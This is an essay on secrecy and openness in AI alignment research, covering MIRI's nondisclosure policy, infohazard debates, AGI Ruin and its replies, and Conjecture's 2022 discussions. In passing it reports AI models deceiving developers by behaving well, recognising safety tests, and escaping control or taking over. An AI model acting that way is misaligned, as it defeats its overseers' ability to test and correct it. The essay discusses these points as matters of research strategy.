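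His evidence came from closed retreats and research rooms, where everyone knew that an idea could leave only after a long, irritating bureaucratic process and with everyone's active support. Researchers said they could think more freely there and that their brainstorming ranged further. Davidmanheim, commenting on *On MIRI's new research directions* (Bensinger, 2018), a LessWrong link to the announcement, said this matched his experience of biosecurity. People there avoid publicly discussing how to prevent certain threats because doing so could prompt bad actors to look into them, and he thought that separating what they think about from what they discuss had a real downside.

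Soares didn't say how many researchers or retreats he was relying on, and researchers can feel freer without getting better results. The retreats may also have worked for other reasons. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Bourgon noted that small alignment and effective altruism retreats often produce unusually good conversations. He attributed much of their energy to their novelty and limited length, and a closed retreat would also be novel and short. A better test would have compared open and closed retreats that were otherwise similar.

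Secrecy may also have helped researchers think less about how their work would look to others, a benefit that would exist even if the research were harmless. Soares found that this concern takes up a surprising amount of people's attention. He didn't consider avoiding it a major reason for the policy, but Ben Pace, commenting under Bensinger's link, found the reason persuasive. Pace quoted the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck, who said that three years of working alone in the 1940s had taught him not to rely on what other mathematicians considered settled.

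### The costs for outsiders

Soares expected the policy to make it harder for MIRI to recruit researchers, get outside feedback and raise money, and he thought keeping secrets would itself be a burden. He expected these drawbacks to be substantial, and thought MIRI would probably experience most of them in full. The policy would also make it harder for people elsewhere who were pursuing deconfusion to collaborate on the new work. He acknowledged this drawback, but could only suggest that they get in touch or consider joining MIRI.

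TurnTrout, who was planning a dissertation on AI systems with limited effects, said it would be frustrating to duplicate MIRI's insights, although he thought the policy might be beneficial. Donald Hobson argued that someone who might join MIRI in five years needs to read its work now, both to learn the subject and to find out if they are suited to it. He suggested that MIRI put rough scraps online once it was confident that a subject was safe, because dedicated people would still read them.

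John_Maxwell, also commenting under Bensinger's link, pointed out that duplication has an advantage. He described a NASA practice in which three teams independently build the same software and the final system uses the majority answer, since the teams are unlikely to make the same mistake in the same place. If each version is wrong 10 percent of the time, independently of the others, the majority is wrong only 2.8 percent of the time. Alignment teams that don't read one another's work may also be less likely to make the same mistakes. But NASA's system depends on comparing the three answers, which teams can't do if they keep their answers private.

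He also noticed that MIRI used "optimization" in two senses: finding the best value of a mathematical function, and an agent changing the world to suit its preferences. He thought these had little in common and that MIRI was confusing itself unnecessarily. Whether or not he was right, deconfusion was supposed to solve this kind of problem, and he could raise it only because the text was public.

Pace thought the policy was a very bad strategy for building a field of alignment research, but that it made sense for an organisation focused entirely on its own progress.

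### Judging work that nobody can read

In a forum discussion of MIRI's secrecy, one critic shared Cotra's suspicion that silence can hide weak work, and added that an organisation's staff might enjoy believing they have exciting secrets. The critic said donors can't give people money just because they claim to be doing good. Another participant had mixed feelings about the policy but wasn't worried that MIRI would abuse it, and expected that staff were working much as before, with more direction. That judgement may have been good, but people who knew less about MIRI couldn't easily make it themselves.

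Another participant suggested that a funder could fund a researcher with a good record without accepting the conclusions that researcher drew from unpublished work. This is a sensible answer to the funder's problem, but other researchers still can't use or criticise the results.

The policy soon made even MIRI's public research harder to judge. In its review of 2018, MIRI compared its published results with predictions by Scott Garrabrant, who led its theoretical work on reasoning and decision-making. A score of 1 meant limited progress, 2 meant weak-to-modest progress, and 3 meant modest progress.

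| Research area | Predicted score | Score for published work |
|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | 3 | 2 |
| How an agent can model a world that contains it | 3 | 1 |
| How an agent can rely on successors or helpers | 2 | 1 |
| How to stop an agent's parts working against each other | 2 | 2 |
| Other | 2 | 2 |

The published work scored lower than predicted in three of the five areas. But MIRI had kept more of its research private than Garrabrant expected, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the research had gone badly or MIRI had withheld the better results. MIRI then decided not to register predictions for 2019, ending a useful public test, because the policy made it too hard to predict what MIRI would disclose.

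The policy doesn't seem to have reduced MIRI's total income. MIRI raised just over $5.1 million in 2018, 27 percent of it from Open Philanthropy. For 2020, MIRI listed about $6.4 million in support, 69 percent of it from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's share may have grown because a large funder can ask questions in private that small donors can't. But MIRI held no formal fundraiser that winter, and its 2018 donations included a gift of about $1 million from one individual, so the increase may have had little to do with secrecy.

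### The claim that almost no AI idea is safe to publish

MIRI's rule applied only to its own research. A later LessWrong post argued that alignment researchers in general should share AI ideas only in private, with other alignment researchers they trust. The author thought the important question was whether an idea helps alignment more than it helps capabilities. The author argued that almost no idea does, because far more people work on capabilities, with far more money, and because a small change to an alignment method can produce a dangerous system. Like Bostrom, the author thought that even repeating a published idea could do harm. The author knew of no infrastructure for sharing research privately and suggested that people keep their ideas to themselves.

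One critic replied that nobody can think about aligning AI without thinking about AI, and that the best people can't do their best thinking under "paranoid secrecy". Another warned that people afraid to talk about capabilities may become afraid to think about them. This seems to contradict Soares, who found that secrecy made thinking easier. But MIRI's researchers could still talk to one another, whereas an independent researcher who followed the post's advice might have nobody to talk to.

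Another reply argued that if ending publication slowed safety research by half, it would do far more harm than good. If capabilities researchers outnumber safety researchers by at least ten to one, and both groups are equally able, then moving every safety researcher to capabilities would speed up that work by less than 10 percent. Accidental spillover from safety research should have a much smaller effect.

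This calculation assumes that progress depends mainly on the number of researchers, but one person's idea can contribute more than that person's share of the workforce. Someone gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's judgements of its answers. This helped OpenAI turn a text predictor into a generally useful product. The critic doubted that this was a good example and thought people concerned about safety had probably sped up AI mainly by working directly on capabilities.

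Several critics thought an ordinary post by a little-known researcher was unlikely to have much effect. One said it is hard to come up with an idea that helps capabilities a lot, and also hard to persuade anyone to try it without strong experimental evidence or a reputation for being right. AI developers already have more ideas than they can test, so the valuable information is which ones work. Another critic agreed but would still think twice about publishing a tested trick that made training cheaper. It seems more useful to take extra care with new methods that have good experimental results than to treat nearly all AI ideas alike, since speculation by an unknown author would usually be safe to post.

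The post's author had already argued that a small push in the wrong direction is still wrong. That is true, but the critics think most safety work pushes in the right direction. The author and the critics disagree mainly about how much current alignment research helps with alignment. If it hardly helps, even slight spillover makes publishing it a mistake.

It is hard to settle with examples whether alignment research advances capabilities. One critic could think of very few such advances, if any, and asked supporters of secrecy to name some, or to let a trusted third party check any that were too dangerous to name. Someone who agreed with the post declined to give examples because that would defeat the purpose. This is consistent, but it gives sceptics no new reason to believe the claim.

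In the comments, the author explained the post's purpose more cautiously. The author thought that some people publish without weighing the decision, and that those who do weigh it may overestimate the benefits. Someone could accept both points and still publish most of their work.

### A private place to share research

Researchers who worry about spillover still need others to read their work. In September 2022, the forum user porby proposed a system for sharing research that wasn't obviously safe to publish, in *Private alignment research sharing and coordination*. Organisations were beginning to write rules for containing sensitive ideas, and Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* also stressed that researchers need to share information to coordinate. But porby knew of no good way to share information between organisations, other than informal habits such as passing Google Docs around.

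One of porby's imaginary users discovers a trick that greatly improves a small AI model. The trick might help with safety, but telling the wrong person could speed up AI development, and the researcher doesn't know anyone well enough to ask. Another wants to check whether anyone is already working on a project without drawing attention to an obscure subject that could advance AI capabilities. A third works for a large company that doesn't care about a safety result but won't release it in case it reveals future products.

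Under the proposal, anyone could submit questions, papers or code, but people would need explicit approval to read them. Only a handful of people could see the most sensitive material, and contracts would back up the technical security. Some of the people with access would also have to look through submissions and advise those without it.

porby then asked about a dozen people in the field about the idea. They thought it might be useful if it took off, but it didn't solve a problem that any of them had, and nobody was enthusiastic about doing the coordination. porby also expected that people in large organisations wouldn't submit anything they wouldn't publish openly. The proposal seemed to need highly trusted, well-informed people to manage other people's secrets instead of doing research, and porby concluded that it didn't fill the gap well.

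In January 2023 another forum user argued that porby had been wrong to look for problems that individual researchers felt, because the whole field could be badly coordinated even if none of them noticed. The user suggested that a safety lab, or several labs together, give outsiders access to its internal documents and chat if they signed confidentiality and non-compete agreements, so nobody would have to manage access to each document. But the user recognised that few people might join, because academics want to publish, and that more readers would mean a greater risk of leaks.

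Commenters on the later LessWrong post suggested ways to reduce this risk. One proposed recording who opened each sensitive post and freezing the access of anyone who opened too many, although someone pointed out that readers could still take screenshots. The commenter who proposed this had earlier argued that a private community large enough to compete with AI companies would attract spies, and that one divided enough to stop them would be too lifeless to solve alignment. Another commenter recommended small groups of colleagues who trust one another, discuss the risks before publishing, and perhaps release their work in stages. This is the most practical suggestion because many alignment organisations already work this way, but it doesn't help porby's researcher with no contacts.

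Secrecy could also keep research from AI systems. One person who replied to porby expected advanced AI to learn from the whole internet, including discussions of how to inspect and contain it. If the researcher in our example explains publicly how a model could recognise a safety test, a future model might learn this from her post. porby thought such material was worth keeping out of easily collected training data, but only if this caused little inconvenience, since an AI capable of exploiting the research could probably get it anyway. *Is Open Alignment Research Creating an Infohazard?* argues more strongly that public alignment research could serve as a manual for misaligned systems. This worry applies even to work that can't help anyone build a more powerful AI.

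### What came of the secret research

In December 2019, MIRI thought its new research was making steady progress but was disappointed with the concrete results. MIRI announced in its *December 2020 Newsletter* that it was scaling the work back. Soares wrote in MIRI's strategy update that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. It was moving too slowly, given how soon AGI might arrive. He wasn't sure whether MIRI had carried it out badly, the subject was too difficult, or the underlying theory was wrong. Some staff left, while others tried to rescue the work.

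MIRI had expected the policy to speed up its research significantly. Because the project failed, MIRI has no success to cite as evidence that secrecy helped. The failure doesn't show that secrecy slowed the research either, since the project was highly speculative and might have failed in public too. Clark had hoped for data about the consequences, but one failed project with nothing to compare it to provides very little.

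Publishing the work could at least have helped people learn from its failure. Outside readers might have found a flaw in the theory, or given Soares more reason to blame MIRI's execution. Someone with a similar idea for replacing gradient descent could have read why MIRI lost hope, but the 2020 update describes the approach only in general terms. Soares might reply that an unsuccessful project can still contain insights that would advance AI capabilities, and nobody outside MIRI can tell whether this one did without seeing the work.

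MIRI still published some of its other research. In 2020 this included Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, a way of describing agents without assuming a fixed boundary between them and their surroundings. It also included Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism, which models reasoning when the truth may not be among the possibilities an agent considers. But most of the other research was also private by default, and Bourgon warned that the public part was unrepresentative.

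### From research to public communication

In 2018 Soares insisted that MIRI's purpose was research, not outreach. In 2021 and 2022 staff discussed their views with other researchers and wrote much more about why they were so pessimistic, including Yudkowsky's 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster. In 2023 MIRI made policy change and broad public communication its main work, with the aim of an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, and these were still its top priority at the time of its *April 2024 Newsletter*.

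Bourgon explained that MIRI had become less hopeful that anyone would solve alignment in time and more hopeful that the public and governments would listen. People had responded better than expected after the release of ChatGPT. Yudkowsky's article in TIME, which called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large new training runs, was the magazine's most visited page for a week.

MIRI could make this change without altering its view of infohazards, because arguing that AI may kill everyone doesn't require explaining how to build it. But several of its other reasons for silence no longer applied. In 2018, MIRI had seen explaining its ideas to a wide audience as a distraction from its main work. This became the main work once MIRI wanted something from its readers.

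Some people had doubts about the change. In a note to Bourgon's update, one staff member argued that research was still MIRI's greater strength in the longer term, and thought that technical arguments aimed at regulators and AI companies were needed more than philosophical arguments aimed at the public. A commenter predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence and would discourage people from doing technical research. In late 2024, a member of MIRI's communications team told Roko on the EA Forum that MIRI still did some alignment research, "though much less than before".

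In a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025), a MIRI employee said that MIRI had made its research closed by default years earlier for fear of accelerating progress towards superintelligence. Soares had given this as only one of five reasons. The employee may have been simplifying, but someone who read only this comment would think that this fear was the sole reason for the policy.

The employee also thought people overestimated how much of MIRI's silence came from this fear, which was not why MIRI didn't publish complete lists of its outputs and spending. Someone had suggested that MIRI describe its more dangerous projects by their general type, the hours spent on them, whether they were still active, and any later effects. Donors would then know how much work they were paying for without learning the ideas, but they would still have to trust MIRI about the work's quality.

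## Arguments written down late: Yudkowsky's 2022 list and the replies

Yudkowsky didn't publish a full list of his reasons for expecting AGI to kill everyone until 5 June 2022, when he posted *AGI Ruin* (2022) on LessWrong. MIRI's policy doesn't explain the delay, because it restricted research results. The post has 43 numbered points. In the first nine, he argues that humanity has to solve alignment and must succeed on its first dangerous attempt. The next 27 cover technical obstacles, and the last seven cover the field's failings.

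### Why the list came late

Yudkowsky began by admitting that he had failed several times to write a well-organised list. People had different reasons for thinking they would survive AGI, and each wanted theirs answered first. Some were loudly upset when he started elsewhere. He gave up on finding a good order and published a "poorly organized list of individual rants" because the alternative was publishing nothing.

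Near the end of the list, Yudkowsky added that he had been busy with other things for the last five years or so. Lack of time can't be the whole explanation, since he had already tried and failed several times to write it. By his account, he published in 2022 because he had decided to accept a worse text than he wanted. He didn't mention infohazards as a reason for the delay, and he wrote that a civilisation on course to survive would have a written plan that wasn't secret.

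Yudkowsky also thought that someone else should have written the list. In his view, a core alignment researcher is someone who could have produced it from scratch and without prompting. Apparently nobody else had, which he took as a sign that nobody else could. He allowed that some people might have the knowledge but be unable to write clearly, though he wasn't hopeful. He said he had tried very hard to find a replacement for himself before his health got worse.

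Yudkowsky's own history is a good argument against this inference. He had known most of these points for years without publishing a list of them, so anyone who applied his test in 2021 would have concluded that he couldn't write one either.

Paul Christiano, who then ran the Alignment Research Center (ARC), thought other researchers simply had different priorities. He saw the list as mostly rhetoric or teaching, and thought its choice of important ideas reflected Yudkowsky's particular interests. He pointed out that an ARC report on getting AI systems to reveal what they know covers at least ten difficulties that are as serious as the roughly 20 technical ones in the list, and that about half of them are also in the list. Even if this shows only that ARC's researchers can find such problems, as Yudkowsky could reply, that is more than he gave the field credit for.

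### The published chats

MIRI had already found a way to publish Yudkowsky's arguments without him having to write an essay. From late 2021, it released transcripts of his online chats with people who disagreed with him, including his debate with Ngo. In one, he discusses AGI forecasts with Christiano and Ajeya Cotra. The transcript shows who sent each message and when, and divides the conversation under numbered headings.

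At 15:28 on 20 September, for example, Christiano tells Yudkowsky that he still seems to overestimate how big a jump AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, was. Christiano asks him to picture a graph of the quality of chess programs over time and consider whether neural networks would make a noticeable jump in it. In a later transcript, Rob Bensinger of MIRI says he is confused about how the claim that innovations almost always have little impact supports the view that AI will advance gradually. An essay would probably have left out both Christiano's challenge and Bensinger's confusion.

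The chats also avoided the problem that had made Yudkowsky's earlier lists fail. He didn't have to guess which objection to answer first, because the other person had just raised it. But one reader found the series long and difficult, and recommended a shorter exchange between Yudkowsky and Christiano in the comments on LessWrong. Another read two of their discussions and still couldn't tell why the disagreement mattered, since both men seemed to think alignment was hard.

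*AGI Ruin* had a milder version of the same problem. *Summary of "AGI Ruin"* exists because its writer found the original longer and less organised than they would have liked. Because Yudkowsky published a rough text, someone else could distil it, which he had been unable to do himself.

In their debate, Ngo pressed Yudkowsky for predictions about the future, and Yudkowsky seemed confused that he cared about them. Ngo later said this made him think Yudkowsky's intuitions were less solid than Yudkowsky believed. When someone asked whether an expert's intuitions could be correct even if the expert couldn't explain them, Ngo agreed that they could, but thought they should usually lead to successful predictions. He also thought that if Yudkowsky was relying on ideas he didn't want to share publicly, he should say that he was, so people could take it into account.

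### What the list brought out

On 19 June, two weeks after the list, Christiano (2022) published *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, with 19 agreements and 27 disagreements. He wrote it in the same rambling style as the list and stated most of the disagreements without arguing for them. He agreed that AI had a good chance of permanently taking power from humanity, and that many alignment projects made no progress on the key difficulties. He thought Yudkowsky was far too confident about most of the rest.

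In the comments, Christiano put the risk of losing control of the future in this way at about 20 percent, and contrasted that with 99.99 percent. One reader was relieved, having guessed that his figure was between 30 and 90 percent. Christiano was a prominent researcher who had just written 46 points on the subject, but an interested reader still couldn't infer his overall estimate until he gave it. In August, a post set out what members of DeepMind's alignment team thought of Yudkowsky's arguments.

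A mathematics graduate student who was moving into alignment then said that he had privately written a list of disagreements when *AGI Ruin* came out. He compared it with Christiano's and found that ten objections appeared on both. These included doubts about Yudkowsky's claims on how well AI systems generalise, how far people can understand their inner workings, and whether researchers could use some AI systems to check others. Both men thought that nobody else had written such a list because it wasn't a priority.

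The overlap is some evidence that Christiano's objections weren't peculiar to him, although the two had probably read much of the same material, and the student matched the points after seeing Christiano's post. The student's list also had three points that Christiano's lacked. One was that companies might have to solve some alignment problems to sell their products, since nobody can use an AI to run a power grid if it keeps doing unsafe things. Without the comment, readers wouldn't have had this evidence or the new objections.

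Yudkowsky asked why he had kept the list private, and whether people were afraid to disagree until Christiano did. The student tried to give his true reasons, in order of importance:

1. Turning the list into a proper post would have taken a lot of effort.
2. He wasn't well known, and feared that people would treat his opinions as the ramblings of a newcomer with a shallow understanding. He was especially careful of his reputation while changing careers.
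3. He expected someone more established to write a better reply.
4. He was generally anxious about posting his thoughts.
5. He was angry about *AGI Ruin*, and worried that his reply would sound angrier than he wanted.

He added that he was going to teach a Harvard course on decision theory and had thought of inviting Yudkowsky to give a guest lecture, and that this accounted for perhaps 1 percent of his hesitation.

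Christiano's post made it easier for the student to share his objections, because he could write a short comparison instead of a full post and was no longer the first to object. Since both changes came at once, we can't tell from his disclosure how much of his earlier silence was due to effort and how much to fear, though he ranked effort first himself.

### The first critical try

Both lists included an objection to Yudkowsky's third point, that people have to get alignment right on the "first critical try", meaning the first time they run an AI that could kill everyone if it were misaligned. He argued that people can learn from the failures of weaker systems, but nobody would be left to learn if this one failed. He thought most of the danger came from this.

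Christiano replied that Yudkowsky often switched between this claim and a much stronger one, that people can't learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before the critical try. He accepted the first claim but rejected the stronger one. For example, researchers already had small models of alignment failures to experiment on, and standards for understanding AI systems that they couldn't yet meet.

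Readers can check this charge because both texts are public. Yudkowsky's third point says people can gather "all sorts of information" from weaker systems, so he doesn't make the stronger claim there. His pessimism about experiments comes from points 12 and 13, where he argues that many problems won't appear in weak systems, or will come back after a first fix. His example is an AI that behaves well to deceive its developers. If this problem appears about as early as the average one, around half of the problems of superintelligent AI will appear later.

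Christiano thought researchers could study deception in advance. In his view, the later problems hardly matter if researchers fail to solve deception, because people will be dead anyway, and solving it would let them go on to study those problems. He also saw no reason to expect a sudden jump from weak systems to dangerous ones, since developers would keep training their systems as intelligence gradually increased.

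An example with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose safety requires solving ten independent problems. Researchers have a 98 percent chance of solving each problem they can study before the critical try, and a 50 percent chance of solving each one that first appears during it. If they can study k of the ten beforehand, their chance of solving all ten is 0.98^k × 0.5^(10 − k).

| Problems they can study beforehand | Chance of solving all ten |
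|---|---|
| 5 | 3% |
| 9 | 42% |
| 10 | 82% |

Every row has a first critical try, so the phrase doesn't settle Yudkowsky and Christiano's main disagreement, which is about which row is closest to reality. The answer affects what people should work on. Christiano thought the lack of a second chance made the institutional problem vastly harder, because companies can build valuable products without solving alignment and nothing forces them to solve it in time. He thought it had a much smaller effect on the scientific problem.

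The student's private list had a shorter version of the objection, that Yudkowsky's framing "downplays the importance of trial-and-error". While it stayed private, nobody could point out that Yudkowsky had allowed for learning from weaker systems, or ask which later point the student rejected. The public exchange made the disagreement much more precise but didn't resolve it, because neither man showed how many problems would appear early.

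Publication also exposed a mistake of Christiano's. In his 22nd disagreement, he had suggested that AI systems might make human contributions to alignment obsolete while still worse than humans in many ways. He agreed in the comments that this was incorrect, and the post now marks the phrase as retracted.

### Bensinger's diagnosis

In the same month, Bensinger argued that a lack of written arguments was not the main obstacle. He was responding to a Twitter discussion about people who build AGI despite its dangers, in which one participant had said that nobody had laid out the case for the risks very clearly. Bensinger disagreed and linked to more than 40 texts that made the case, from informal introductions to technical papers. He accepted that someone could write a much better introduction, but thought the existing ones should have been enough.

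Bensinger thought the core problem was that people were nervous about whether their private thoughts were in the Overton window, the range of opinions that people consider acceptable to voice. A machine learning researcher who becomes worried about AGI usually doesn't tell all her colleagues, because the subject sounds like science fiction and they may take her worry as an attack on their field. Her colleagues then don't learn that she has changed her mind, and each of them may feel alone. Bensinger wanted people to be much blunter. He contrasted Stephen Hawking's careful essay on AI with Elon Musk's remark that AGI was "summoning the demon", and argued that Musk had broken the silence in 2014 because he didn't sound careful.

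This is plausible for machine learning researchers in general, though someone at a large technology company gave another reason for their silence. In this person's experience, many were too absorbed in practical problems to form ideas about the distant future. They found it so hard to make their systems do anything useful that they couldn't imagine one improving itself. Such people have no private worries to share and need to hear the arguments.

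Bensinger's explanation works less well for people already in alignment. Fear for his reputation did hold the student back, but he said the effort of writing mattered more. Another researcher in the same discussion had a document on how people's values form, which he thought undermined part of Yudkowsky's case. He hadn't made it into a public post because he feared a bad first explanation would make readers less receptive to a better one. He estimated that perhaps ten people had understood it, and said most readers misunderstood it and gave up. A third person disagreed with *AGI Ruin* in several places, but thought a list of objections would be useless until he had properly written up the ideas behind them.

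These two disagreed in public under their usual forum names, so neither was nervous about admitting it. Being blunt helped with the opinions they could state in a sentence, but they also had arguments they couldn't yet explain, and someone still had to write those out.

Christiano had a similar complaint about Yudkowsky. Even after reading all 43 points, he thought that the arguments behind Yudkowsky's confidence mostly hadn't been "written down publicly" in a form that people could examine. This doesn't contradict Bensinger, because the two were talking about different claims. Dozens of texts explained why AGI might be dangerous, but far fewer argued carefully that it would almost certainly kill everyone.

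### Who can afford to be rough

Bensinger also tried to set an example of candour. In a later EA Forum discussion, a critic objected that he had published MIRI's low opinion of the strategic thinking at leading AI companies without first contacting the companies. Bensinger defended sharing unfinished thoughts. He thought heavily polished texts hide people's real reasons behind more respectable ones, and that private review pulls authors towards what everyone else thinks. He wanted forum discussion to feel more like a casual conversation between peers at an academic conference.

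The critic replied that the EA community took MIRI seriously whatever it wrote, so its staff were hardly typical of people who worry about making mistakes in public. Their candour could even lead people in weaker positions to stay quiet when they disagree, if a prominent person's criticism carries weight even when it is flawed. The critic suggested that Bensinger look for flawed but promising work by little-known people and tell readers what was valuable in it.

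Bensinger liked the suggestion but wanted to do both, because he thought newcomers follow the example of established members. The critic doubted that sharing your own thoughts freely does much to make others share theirs. The critic also thought MIRI had taught people not to worry about being polite to OpenAI, but had been less successful with the higher-level message.

The reactions to *AGI Ruin* mostly support the critic. Yudkowsky had written that a billion dollars spent on the field would produce "mostly noise". One commenter told him that, because of his position, many readers would conclude they should shut up even if they thought they had a solution. Another said they would never post their questions and criticisms on LessWrong, because Yudkowsky or someone who had learned from him would answer harshly. A third thought that people who disagreed with Yudkowsky or any other famous user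 had to meet a much higher standard before anyone listened.

Some people reacted differently. One trusted Yudkowsky more because he obviously wasn't trying to look professional, and would have asked him first for an opinion on their plans. Another guessed that the usual reasons for not publishing mattered more than fear of disagreeing with high-status people, and thought LessWrong made it fairly clear that it valued good criticism.

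Christiano's post has 889 points, although he argued for little of what it says. A student in the discussion had posted a few half-baked ideas about alignment on LessWrong, and people mostly ignored them. He now intended to work his ideas out fully, post them elsewhere, or not bother. The quality of the posts may explain much of the difference in reception, but readers also use an author's name to decide what is worth their time. The student said LessWrong had a fair number of posts by people with a shallow understanding of alignment, and he didn't blame readers for initially assuming that his would be another.

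An unknown author therefore has to polish a post partly to show that she is worth reading, but Christiano could skip that work. If the researcher with the argument about safety tests is new to the field, she can't conclude from his success that her four rough pages will get a serious reply.

One commenter suggested a place for ideas that people expected to be bad, reasoning that they wouldn't share such ideas anywhere else. Someone soon opened threads for half-baked safety ideas on LessWrong and the EA Forum. Another commenter passed on advice from a book about preventing disasters, which says that encouraging subordinates to criticise is often not enough. It says leaders should also admit their own mistakes and schedule regular conversations, so that nobody has to take the initiative to raise a problem. An outsider can also hold these conversations, since workers are sometimes franker with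 someone who isn't their boss.

### Later assessments

In LessWrong's review of 2022 posts, one reviewer thought that most people working on alignment had always held views closer to Christiano's than to Yudkowsky's, and that *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* had given them something to point to. The reviewer still sent it to people who had got the idea from social media that a single "safety" camp was arguing with a camp of optimists. The reviewer also concluded that it can be useful for people just to state their beliefs, even without much justification.

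That is a good reason for researchers to publish short lists of opinions, though such lists help only if readers already care what the author thinks. Another reviewer still had to work out what lay behind Christiano's 27 disagreements, and traced them mainly to different views on how fast AI would advance, whether researchers could align systems built with existing methods, and what sort of arguments people should listen to.

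People also kept answering Yudkowsky's list. In September 2024, Noosphere89 (2024) turned a comment into a full post, *My disagreements with "AGI ruin"*, after another user suggested how to format the quotations. Yudkowsky never found an order that suited everyone, but he numbered his points, so critics could answer them in whatever order they chose.

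## When employers do not approve: the 2022 Conjecture discussions

Bensinger wanted alignment researchers to say bluntly what they think, but a researcher at a company may need her employer's permission first. Conjecture, a small AI company, ran into this problem at the end of 2022, when it tried to hold and publish a series of debates about alignment. It had formed only that March, with three founders and five early employees, according to Conjecture (2022).

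### Two hours on Slack

Miotti (2023) wrote in *2022 Conjecture AI Discussions* that the discussions aimed to bring out people's positions, find the points their disagreements depended on, and make the debates public whenever possible. Conjecture modelled them on MIRI's series of published chats, which had ended with *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (Shah and Yudkowsky, 2022). Conjecture's organisers thought that people who discuss their beliefs only in private tend to drift between inconsistent positions, sometimes without noticing. They also expected commenters to catch mistakes and later arguments to improve on the published ones.

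Conjecture invited people from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic, ARC, MIRI, and the funders Open Philanthropy and the FTX Future Fund, as well as some independent researchers. It gave priority to people from the companies trying to build AGI.

Each pair would type to each other for about two hours in a private Slack channel, with a moderator when possible. The default question was how hard alignment is, because Conjecture disagreed with most people about it. The organisers would then tidy the transcript and write a summary. Participants could clarify what they had said, remove anything they considered an infohazard or a public relations risk, or veto publication. The organisers offered the veto because people at AI companies expected their leadership and communications teams to scrutinise what they said.

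These terms removed several obstacles that researchers had complained about elsewhere. Participants didn't need to write an essay or polish their messages, and they could remove mistakes before strangers saw them. Most of the people the organisers contacted were very interested, but many checked with their organisations and then said they wouldn't get approval to share their positions publicly.

### Which organisations refused

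One commenter compared the invitation list with the participant list. People from ARC, DeepMind and OpenAI had agreed to take part, so the commenter inferred that Anthropic, Open Philanthropy, the FTX Future Fund and MIRI must have stopped their interested staff from doing so. The commenter found this surprising and asked for details. An organiser replied that the original statement was an overgeneralisation and explained what had happened at each of the four organisations.

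| Organisation | Took part? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| ARC | Yes | Conjecture published the discussion with Paul Christiano |
| DeepMind | Yes | Conjecture published the discussion with Rohin Shah |
| OpenAI | Yes | OpenAI strongly recommended that its researcher not publish, and the transcript stayed private |
| Anthropic | No | Staff said the company was very strict about public communications and wary of bad publicity |
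| Open Philanthropy, FTX Future Fund, MIRI | No | The people contacted were not interested at the time |

The commenter was therefore right about Anthropic and wrong about the other three. MIRI had its own rule about keeping research internal, but the organiser didn't mention it, and MIRI had discussed supplying a moderator. Employers were an obstacle at two of the seven organisations, Anthropic before the discussions and OpenAI after them. "Many" individuals may still have failed to get approval, since several could have worked at the same company, but the organisers gave no numbers.

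Shah also corrected the impression, which readers could easily have formed, that DeepMind was holding up the publication of his discussion. The organisers had written that a discussion with someone at DeepMind was awaiting approval, in a text that also complained about employers who discourage openness. Shah said that he was that person, that he didn't expect heavy scrutiny, and that he hadn't yet sent the transcript to anyone at DeepMind because the organisers still had to clean it up. He thought it mostly inaccurate to say that DeepMind had discouraged him from discussing AI risk, and pointed to his many forum comments. The conversation took place in December 2022, and Jimenez (2023) published it on 1 May as *Shah (DeepMind) and Leahy (Conjecture) Discuss Alignment Cruxes*. Ordinary editing caused at least part of that delay.

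The organisers said they would shortly publish the discussion with the fourth participant, John Wentworth, but it isn't in Miotti's series. Wentworth was independent, so an employer's disapproval can hardly be the reason. Even when the format is easy and the participant is willing, someone still has to finish the transcript before a discussion can be published.

The published discussions give some idea of what readers lost when OpenAI advised against publication. In *Christiano (ARC) and GA (Conjecture) Discuss Alignment Cruxes*, Conjecture's Gabriel Alfour attributed his pessimism partly to a race to the bottom between AGI developers. In the other discussion, Connor Leahy of Conjecture put the chance of AI escaping control and causing extinction or something similar at 90 percent, while Shah said it was less likely than not.

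They then found that they disagreed about how quickly a model would go from incoherent behaviour to being coherent enough to take over the world. Shah thought this would take at least a year, and that by then developers might plausibly have trained teams with good tools for noticing and correcting bad behaviour. Leahy expected it to take less than a year, and objected that Shah was assuming researchers would invent tools they didn't yet have. OpenAI's researcher may have had an equally useful answer, but outsiders can't read it.

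### When someone else bears the risk

A researcher who fears criticism has to decide whether to risk her own reputation. In the OpenAI case, the researcher had already taken part and the argument was already written down. Publishing it would have mostly benefited people outside the company, but the company would have suffered much of the damage if a journalist or competitor had used it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that publishing a transcript is worth 10 units to other researchers and 1 unit to the company. There is a 5 percent chance that a journalist will turn a remark in it into a story that harms the company by 60 units, so the expected loss is 3 units. The company expects to end up 2 units worse off and refuses, although publication would leave everyone 8 units better off in total. Letting the researcher remove risky passages helps only if she can predict which remark will cause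 trouble. Reviewing the transcript also takes staff time, which the company saves by refusing before the discussion takes place.

One commenter assumed that nervous human resources or legal staff were a more likely cause than a real danger of leaking ideas that could advance AI. Anthropic staff's comments about bad publicity fit this explanation, but the organisers didn't report OpenAI's reasons. Some employers may also have been reluctant to appear with Conjecture in particular. It was another AI company, and its organisers thought it lacked the status in the field to make the project work. They encouraged someone better known to try again.

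### Mistaking it for fear or lack of time

Outsiders can't easily tell whether a researcher is silent because they are waiting for permission, busy, or afraid. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic, described how these causes combine, in a 2024 discussion of *Asks for Anthropic*, a list of requests to the company. One request was that Anthropic encourage its staff to discuss their views with outsiders, as long as they kept the company's secrets and made clear that they weren't speaking for it.

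Hatfield-Dodds said he already felt welcome to do this, but that it took far more effort than people might think. He asked readers to imagine a long conversation about AI risk in which they couldn't reveal anything they had learned from LessWrong. They would need an independent public source for every claim and have to replace any revealing term or analogy. He routinely showed his comments to several colleagues before posting and often redrafted them, including the one he was writing. He guessed that most of his colleagues rarely posted because it was "absolutely exhausting", and because people treated anyone who misremembered something as a liar. He also called the community around AI safety the most hostile he spent any time in.

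For one of those colleagues, much of the work of posting would come from having to protect her employer's secrets. She could truthfully say that she had no time to post or that she found the forum unpleasant, but a friendlier forum or a transcriber would not help her work out which facts she was free to mention.

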